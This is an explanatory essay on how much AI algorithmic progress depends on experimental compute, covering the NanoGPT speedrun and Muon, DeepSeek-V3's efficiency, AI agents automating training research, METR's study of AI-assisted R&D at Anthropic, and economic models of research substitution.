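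A typical price for renting an eight-H100 server is $24 an hour, so $3,500 pays for about six days. If all 38 contributors had spent that much, their experiments would have taken about eight months of server time. Nobody has counted the real total, which may be lower because ten people account for 90% of the speedup. But this estimate leaves out people who tried and never set a record, as well as the experiments behind the methods that contestants borrowed.

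### Muon

Muon has become the contest's best-known invention. Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced it in October 2024, after Jordan and others worked out many of its details in another contest, to train small image classifiers. Muon also builds on published mathematics, including a paper by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse that suggested a fast way to do its main calculation.

Most of a Transformer's parameters are in matrices. AdamW scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts the changes to a whole matrix together.

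Muon starts with a matrix G, a running average of the weight changes computed from recent batches of text. Like any matrix, G can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V describe separate directions and S contains the strength of each, called its singular value. If a few strengths are much larger than the rest, their directions dominate the update. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction nearly the same strength.

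Computing U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead divides G by its overall size to get a matrix X, then repeats this calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each repetition changes a strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ without changing the directions. For example, if a matrix has two directions with strengths of 10 and 1, dividing the matrix by its overall size reduces them to 0.995 and 0.0995. After one repetition they are 0.70 and 0.34, and after five they are 0.70 and 0.71. The strengths don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters. The calculation adds less than 2% to training time because it uses only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly.

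Jordan claims that the contest's small model needs about two-thirds as much training text with Muon as with Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. In *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project that isolates the contest's individual changes, the same tuned model took 10 minutes 15 seconds to train with AdamW and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a 1.7× speedup.

The advantage appears to be smaller in larger models. In controlled studies, Wen, Qiu and their colleagues measured it at between 1.1× and 1.4× for models with a little over a billion parameters. Jordan also scaled the contest's October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test at a cost of $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That 2.5× saving came from all the changes made up to then, including Muon.

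METR notes that the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon. The company Moonshot paid for Kimi K2's training run, which tested a version of Muon at about a trillion parameters. The contestants could invent Muon and measure its benefit on one server, but they could not have run a test that large.

### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Karpathy also wrote nanochat, the program that matches the largest GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000, and used many of the contest's discoveries in it. According to *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026), OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at a rental price of $8 an hour each. The nanochat run takes about three hours on an eight-H100 server at $24 an hour. Its target is GPT-2's combined score on 22 sets of test questions. According to *nanochat*, the program's guide, a later version takes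 two hours and costs $48.

Byrnes roughly estimated that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold fall, which leaves about 100× for better methods, more efficient use of chips and better data. Gundlach estimates that the price of computation fell by about 11×, which would leave about 55×.

Karpathy's 2024 version also ran on H100s, so comparing its cost with that of the January 2026 version doesn't depend on how much cheaper chips became after 2019. The cost fell from $576, by Jordan's figures, to $73, nearly an eightfold reduction. The comparison is approximate because the two versions had to match GPT-2 on different tests.

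The 700-fold fall in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. METR cites an estimate of 707× by Parker Whitfill, one of the paper's authors. The estimate assumes the same hardware throughout, so faster chips do not explain the fall, although software that uses chips more efficiently explains part of it. The speedrun contributed a factor of 31 up to March 2026, which implies that earlier improvements contributed a factor of about 23.

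With hardware excluded, the gain is about 700× for the speedrun and between 55× and 100× for nanochat. One likely reason for the gap is that speedrun contestants tuned their program for one small model and one target loss, while Karpathy had to match a larger model on a broad set of questions. Both figures depend on uncertain estimates of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

Karpathy did much of his testing on a smaller model that trains in about five minutes. Many, but not all, of the ideas that worked there also helped the full-size model. Most of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun contest, though some of the contest's methods did not help. Karpathy found that the best optimiser settings changed with model size, and he advises testing them at the size that will be used. The $73 covers one run of the finished program and excludes the experiments that produced it.

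### Automated search

Because speedrun entries are quick to test, researchers also use the contest to see whether AI agents can improve training methods on their own. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, has 19 tasks. In each, an agent starts with the code from a past record and tries to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints. Across 6,840 runs, even the best agents recovered less than half of the speedup people had achieved.

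METR lists four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that contestants set with the help of AI agents. One agent discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR also credits some speedups in nanochat to Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes and tests code.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a large search by two agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They competed in a version of the contest where entrants try to reach the target loss in the fewest steps and may change only the optimiser and a few related settings. In two weeks, they made about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 chip-hours, or about ten weeks on an eight-chip server. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 in the human entry that Prime Intellect used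 for comparison.

The agents mostly tuned and combined methods that people had already published. In one stage of the project, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. They also made basic mistakes, such as stopping runs before the learning rate had finished falling, or testing a new optimiser without adjusting the learning rate.

METR gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each and had them start from record 78. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. Two older models seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, so $10,000 would have bought about 4%. The contest's maintainer called the models' changes "mostly fiddling with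 knobs" and thought only 50% to 60% of their speedup was worth keeping.

Newer models did better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs with 18 models on the same optimiser contest. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in about nine days. This was 82% of the reduction that humans had achieved with their record of 2,600 steps. In the main contest, AI-driven research by the company Recursive cut the record by 3% in June 2026, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

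In the earlier searches, thousands of experiments did not make up for a lack of new ideas. This supports the contributor who said ideas were the bottleneck, at least for a model that trains in minutes. Neither Prime Intellect nor METR reports testing the agents' discoveries on larger models, where the maintainer expected many of the changes METR collected to be less useful.

The agents' budgets also leave out the computing used to train the models behind them. The 10,000 runs would take one server about ten weeks, but the largest training runs would take it about a thousand years. People with a single server could use this kind of search only if they already had a copy of a capable model and enough hardware to run it.

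## How laboratories with less computing power have fared

Some companies build large language models with about a tenth of their richest rivals' compute. If finding better methods depends mainly on large experiments, these companies should find fewer improvements and fall behind.

This natural experiment is imperfect because laboratories with less computing power learn from the leaders. They read the leaders' papers, hire their former staff and can train on text that the leaders' models produce. Their computing power is also small only relative to the leaders'. DeepSeek, the best-known example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, about 250 times as many as the eight-H100 server has. Its record shows what a laboratory can do with fewer chips than the leaders have, but not with almost none.

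### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

DeepSeek reported that training V3, which it released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU hours on H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for most training arithmetic. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks.

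The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token shows where the saving came from.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million | 11 |

Nearly all of the gap came from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Both companies got roughly the same number of useful operations per second from each chip, so faster software does not explain the gap.

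DeepSeek still needed good engineering to reach that speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens must move between chips to reach their experts, and the H800's slow connections make this harder. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moves tokens while the chips are calculating, and used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. The chip-hours do not show how much these methods, or others such as multi-head latent attention and multi-token prediction, improved V3's scores.

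Llama was also easy to beat on efficiency because Meta had chosen an ordinary Transformer, which it expected to be more stable in training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that laboratories with more compute make such choices because a failed experiment with a new design wastes more compute when the training run is many times larger, while a shortage of compute pushes laboratories to take risks that could save a lot of it. DeepSeek, however, built on large mixture-of-experts models that Google researchers had published years earlier. It improved the design by using many smaller experts and finding better ways to share work among them.

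The 2.8 million hours cover only the official training run and, according to DeepSeek, exclude earlier research and ablations. The experiments Barnett could count for three of V3's methods used about an eighth as much compute as V3's training run, and experiments on failed ideas would add to that total.

The figure also omits the compute behind other models that helped train V3. DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to produce some of V3's post-training data. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. The accusation does not show how much V3 in particular gained from those outputs.

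DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought that the company still needed chips despite its clever methods. In a 2024 interview he said that its problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories, because their training methods and data were less efficient, needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result.

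### What Chinese laboratories said later

In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The company planned to close the gap by using more compute for training.

A month later, Justin Lin, then technical lead of the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, said that his team was short of compute for research. Serving customers used up most of what it had, he said, while OpenAI and its American rivals put huge amounts into their next generation of models. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

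These people had reasons to ask for more chips, so their statements are weak evidence about how much more chips would help. Epoch AI's figures show less change. As of April 2026, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on its index of benchmark scores had stayed roughly constant, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Epoch AI's author guesses that the gap in total compute had not changed much either, which would explain why the Chinese laboratories had not fallen further behind.

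### Ways to make up for a tenfold gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To compete despite such a gap, a laboratory can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI doubts these are enough to close the gap completely.

Poorer laboratories have invented useful methods. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same problem several times and is rewarded for answers that beat the group's average. This removes the need for a second model to predict how well each attempt should do. But Epoch AI observes that richer companies developed many of the most important innovations, including the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. These companies have more compute to test ideas, and they can also pay more for talent. Junior research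 scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. So the richer companies' record reflects their staff as well as their compute, and the Transformer took little compute to invent.

Copying is often quicker than inventing because rivals already know that the method works. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, including DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, and its speculative guess is that o1 took ten times as much.

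A laboratory that copies a method still needs time to get it working, and a new training run may then take another three months. Richer laboratories can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their models and methods.

Distillation more clearly helps laboratories with less computing power. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, a version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored only 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI's author cites about 4 billion tokens as enough for this kind of training. The eight-H100 server could train a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens in about 15 hours. But the Qwen model had already been through an expensive pretraining run, and DeepSeek had to train R1 before it could use R1's answers.

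An author at Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces compute needs severalfold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of tasks. Distillation can also raise benchmark scores more than general ability.

Laboratories behind the frontier, as a group, seem to catch up quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year. The estimate can include distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of stronger ones, so it measures how much compute developers need to reproduce an ability once stronger models exist, not how much they would have needed to discover the methods.

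### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went into the final training runs of models it released. Earlier press reports had put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $1 billion on compute for research and $3 billion on compute for training, which suggested that experiments take a minority of a laboratory's compute.

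The two accounts probably differ in what they count as training. A company's training budget can include large trial runs, failed runs and models that it never releases. Epoch AI counts these as research, and counts only the final runs of released models as training.

How a company classifies trial runs can greatly change its ratio of research to training spending. Suppose it spends $1 billion on small tests, $2.5 billion on large trial runs and unreleased models, and $0.5 billion on the final run of a released model. The ratio is 1:3 if the company counts the $2.5 billion as training, and 7:1 if it counts it as experiments. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would confirm this explanation.

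Epoch AI counts large trial runs as experiments, which makes its definition better suited to the question of what discoveries require. By this definition, it finds that most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

A rich laboratory may run many experiments because it has chips to spare, so the figures for poorer laboratories are better evidence of how much laboratories value experiments. Poorer laboratories could train larger models or serve more customers with the chips they use for experiments, and they can already copy published methods, so their managers evidently think experiments are a better use of the chips.

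### Separating methods from compute

DeepSeek is only one laboratory, and its managers chose which figures to publish. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference in ability came from compute, from methods that spread across the industry, and from advantages particular to one developer, which they call "secret sauce".

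For each model, they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and estimated its training compute from its parameters and tokens. They left out reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1−y)) = a + b·log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term captures gains that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to each model. The fitted value of b is 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the left side by that amount.

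Dividing any other term by b converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. After controlling for compute and developer, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, score 0.692 higher on this scale than models from the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. Shared progress was therefore worth 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so this is about 3.6× a year, in line with other estimates of algorithmic progress.

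Compute at the frontier grew much more. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, took about 8×10^23 FLOP to train. Mertens and colleagues put the best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, at 4×10^27, roughly 5,000 times as much. They conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate, because OpenAI has not published the real one, and it is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that, compute grew by at most about 630×, which is still far more than 7.5×. Compute also remained the main cause of progress at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues removed all models whose compute figures came from the same source as the GPT-4.5 estimate.

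The 7.5× estimate is also uncertain. Applying the same conversion to the fits that Mertens and colleagues report for ten major developers gives only 2.2× for shared progress. Splitting those developers' models at the median training compute gives 1.7× for the half trained with less compute and 51× for the half trained with more. Some of this variation may come from having only 61 models in each half, but a single figure for shared progress clearly obscures large differences between groups of models.

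The equation also attributes part of a new design's benefit to compute if the design helps mainly in large models. The results therefore show that compute and the methods suited to it together explain most progress at the frontier, but old methods might not have performed as well as newer ones even with 5,000 times the compute.

### What the differences between developers measure

By the same conversion, DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, OpenAI about 10 times and Microsoft 60.5 times. The largest gap between developers is about 61 times.

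A company can get such an advantage without a secret algorithm, because the developer term also includes the effects of better data and help from larger "teacher" models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written, and publicly described the approach. DeepSeek's figure is also surprisingly low given its savings on V3, perhaps because the equation gives each company one average for all its models.

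Nvidia's Minitron 4B, one of the efficient small models, shows how leaving out a teacher model's training can overstate the savings. Google's Flan-UL2 reached a 15% score with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Minitron later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. The lower figure, about nine days on the eight-H100 server, covers only the short retraining Nvidia did after cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model that it had trained on 8 trillion tokens. Training that larger model took about 7×10^23 FLOP, more than five times as much as Flan-UL2.

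Models from the same company also vary in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Part of this variation may come from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models and usually have the same training compute in the data. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation and specialisation also contribute, and see the variation as a sign that developers may still be able to make their models much more efficient.

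### How much progress stays unpublished

The study does not directly estimate how much progress comes from methods that companies keep secret. It counts the benefit of an unpublished method as shared progress if several laboratories discover the method or learn it from staff who change jobs. It also counts the benefit one company gets from having better data than the others as secret sauce, even if every method is public.

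Efficiency estimates are least reliable for the companies with the most to keep secret. OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish their training compute, and the estimates for them are so uncertain that they may have no efficiency advantage over small developers. An error in the assumed compute changes the efficiency estimate by the same factor. If a company used a tenth of the assumed compute for all its models, it is ten times as efficient as estimated.

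Patel and Han measured gains of 1.57× a year from public methods and data in small training runs, while common estimates for the whole field start at about 3×. If the field improves 3× a year, public methods and data would account for roughly 40% of that progress on a logarithmic scale. Unpublished methods could explain some of the remaining 60%, but so could larger training runs, different benchmarks and errors in either rate.

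Anthropic acts as though it has valuable secrets. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. According to METR, the company said that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That information could include plans and results as well as methods.

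Such secrets may not last long. Rivals reproduced reasoning models within months of o1, and the best open models have stayed a fairly constant distance behind the frontier. People relying only on published work would therefore lack the newest methods, but probably few of the older ones that had already spread. They might not rediscover the missing methods as quickly as those rivals did, because the rivals had thousands of chips and often had access to the models they were copying.

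### OpenAI's loss record

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which has plenty of compute. Its published record of pretraining loss starts with GPT-3.5, at about 0.99. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

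The ratio is large partly because the earlier decline was slow. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

The change in tokens mentioned earlier may have hidden some progress in 2024, making the early decline look slower than it was. Starting with GPT-4o that year, OpenAI's models divided text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the newer models' loss would look too high compared with GPT-4's. The change could not have caused a sharp fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz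 doubts this but does not rule it out.

Larger training runs could explain much of the fall. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, an exponent mentioned earlier, going from 0.91 to 0.76 with the same methods takes about 37 times as much compute. With an exponent of −0.1, it takes only six times as much. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so even 37 times as much would be less than 10^27 FLOP, which a company of OpenAI's size could plausibly afford in 2026. OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models, so outsiders cannot check this.

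gw suggested that OpenAI applied delayed research and delayed compute together, and the timing fits. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. The next five or six months left enough time for another large training run, which usually takes three or four months.

Loss also doesn't measure a large part of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. That improvement must have come from something other than lower loss, such as better post-training.

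Two broad measures of ability, including the same index, do not show the sharp break in 2026 seen in OpenAI's loss. The Swedish technology site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, to explain this difference, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. This is only a hypothesis, but it means a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not imply sevenfold faster progress in ability.

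### Whether AI assistance explains the acceleration

AI systems now help with research, so they may also have sped up the search for better methods. The best evidence for this is METR's study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

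METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4× when METR included other companies' models.

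In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous forum user nostalgebraist (2024) offers another explanation for why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. The user observes that OpenAI's progress sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and when AI agents were too weak to help much. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have started using large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, most of its acceleration came from a method that OpenAI had already shown to work.

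We can't tell from either explanation what caused the fall in OpenAI's loss. METR studied a different company and measured performance on tasks, not pretraining loss. AI assistance may have helped OpenAI's researchers improve pretraining, but no one has published a test of this.

METR's finding about Anthropic, if correct, applies to researchers who already have a lot of experimental compute and can run many copies of a strong model. Davidson adds that progress might be much slower if training compute stopped growing, because some methods only become useful at a new scale. Anthropic's training compute was still growing while METR studied the company, so the company's record does not show how much AI assistance would help if the number of chips were fixed.

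## Economic estimates of how far researchers can replace experiments

Economists use a formula to describe how researchers and computers together produce better algorithms. They adopted it to ask whether AI systems that do research could greatly speed up progress while the number of chips stays the same. We can also use it to estimate how much progress would slow if most of the chips disappeared but the researchers remained.

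### The research production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the improvement of algorithms with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. K is experimental compute, L is the researchers' work, and F combines the two into research effort. The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the effort only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent φ determines whether improvements become easier or harder to find as algorithms get better.

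The usual choice for F is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is above 1, researchers can still make fairly good progress with little compute. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, for example, an unlimited number of researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips could speed up research at most fivefold. When σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless compute grows in proportion.

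### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up are removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Steady improvement in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

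The return to research, λ/(1 − φ), is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and lists other central estimates from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

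With a return of 1, progress slows quickly once research inputs stop growing. Suppose λ is 1 and a laboratory's algorithms are improving 3× a year when it freezes its staff and compute. The next doubling of efficiency takes about 11 months, the one after that 22 months and the third 44 months, because each doubling requires twice as much research as the last.

A model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly implies that progress depends on continued growth in compute, even though better algorithms account for part of that progress. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

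### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and measured how much compute per researcher rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute.

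They also tried a second version, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest model:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the full training run is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace these experiments at all.

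A hypothetical example shows how the same figures can lead to both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a laboratory responds by using 380 times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by a much larger factor than the price has fallen, so compute and researchers look like easy substitutes, with a σ of 2.58.

Now suppose the training compute of the laboratory's largest model has also grown 380-fold. An experiment at 1% of that model's size needs 380 times as much compute as before and costs 38 times as much. Despite the higher price, the laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before. It would do this if nothing could replace them, so σ is 0.

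Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. Adding training compute to the calculation completely changes the estimate, which should not happen if that version is right. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had no direct data on research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. Training compute was therefore bound to explain most of the variation in research compute.

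The same assumption undermines the second estimate, −0.10. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of experiments near the size of the largest model is the same for every company and year. The estimate then depends only on how staff numbers changed alongside prices and training compute, not on how many experiments the laboratories ran.

The other data also have weaknesses:

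- The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's accounts of laboratory spending put the share of experiments much higher.
- When a company released no major model in a year, Whitfill and Wu reused its training compute from the year before.
- Staff numbers include people who do no research. This is harmless only if their share of the staff stayed constant.
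- Reliable figures for pay cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The rest come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.
- The compute prices depend on guesses about which chips each company was using.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate stayed low in every variation they tried, between −0.77 and 0.13. Their first estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of compute limits what researchers can achieve, so the 0.89 estimate conflicts with their statement that the results stayed qualitatively the same in every variation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both helped to write a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

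### Cutting compute to a thousandth

To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose experimental compute falls to a thousandth of its present level and the number of researchers stays the same. We can set both inputs to 1 before the cut and give them equal weights. These weights are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. With a σ of 2.58, ρ is 0.612 and

F = [0.5 × 0.001^0.612 + 0.5]^(1/0.612) ≈ 0.33

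so a third of the research effort remains.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. One row uses a compute share of 0.67 instead of equal weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would leave about two-thirds for compute. If a laboratory spends efficiently, these shares can serve as weights, because each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. The last column continues the earlier example, in which algorithms were improving at 3× a year before the change.

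| Assumption | σ | Research effort left | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu's first version | 2.58 | 33% | 3 years |
| The same, with data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 16% | 6 years |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 1 | 3% | 29 years |
| Whitfill and Wu's first version, with different compute prices | 0.89 | 1.6% | 58 years |
| Cobb-Douglas, compute share of 0.67 | 1 | 1% | 93 years |
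| No replacement possible | 0 | 0.1% | 910 years |

The figure of 33% is hard to believe. With the same elasticity, cutting compute to zero would still leave 32% of the research effort, even though people could not train a model without a computer. An elasticity that describes how companies responded to falling prices may not apply to a cut this large.

The times in the last column also depend on λ. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, losing effort slows progress less. With λ at 0.5 and the same return to research, a fall in effort to 1% slows progress tenfold at first instead of a hundredfold, and efficiency doubles in about 8 years instead of 93. Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate λ in future work.

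All of these cases assume that the number of researchers stays the same. If it also fell to a thousandth of its original level, research effort would fall to 0.1% whatever the elasticity, because the formula assumes that cutting both inputs by the same factor cuts effort by that factor. The elasticity matters only if a group has lost a larger share of its chips than of its researchers.

### If the models shrink too

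In the second version of the model, the effect of a cut in research compute depends on how large an AI model the group still wants to train. A laboratory with 10^27 FLOP a year for research and a largest training run of 10^26 FLOP can run ten experiments a year at full size. A group with the eight-H100 server has about 10^23 FLOP a year, so it can also run ten full-size experiments if its largest training run is 10^22 FLOP.

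The group's research effort would therefore not fall at all if it shrank its models by the same factor as its compute, even though this version looks worst for people with little compute because researchers cannot replace experiments. But the group would lose the chance to learn about large models, so the value of its research would depend on whether findings about small models are worth having.

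An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a formula for the extreme case mentioned earlier, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them:

C = min(A, T) × T

The usual assumption is C = A × T, where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 1,000 and T then falls to 1, ability falls from 1,000,000 to 1,000 under this assumption. In the extreme case, ability falls to 1 because the group can use almost none of what it knows. Further research of the same kind would then achieve nothing, since the group already has better algorithms than it can use.

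The measurements described earlier are less extreme: filtered text, mixture-of-experts designs and the NanoGPT speedrun's methods all help models that one server can train.

The appendix also suggests that under a lasting shortage of compute, researchers might look for algorithms that make the most of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call it directed technical change when people look for improvements that save whatever is scarce. If this happened in AI research, historical figures would underestimate what a small group could find, but nobody knows by how much.

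### Arguments that compute matters less

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, people who expected a compute shortage to limit AI research had to borrow estimates from other industries. The σ of 0.7 used above comes from American manufacturing, and estimates for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, values in that range would leave between 0.2% and 1.3% of research effort after the thousandfold cut.

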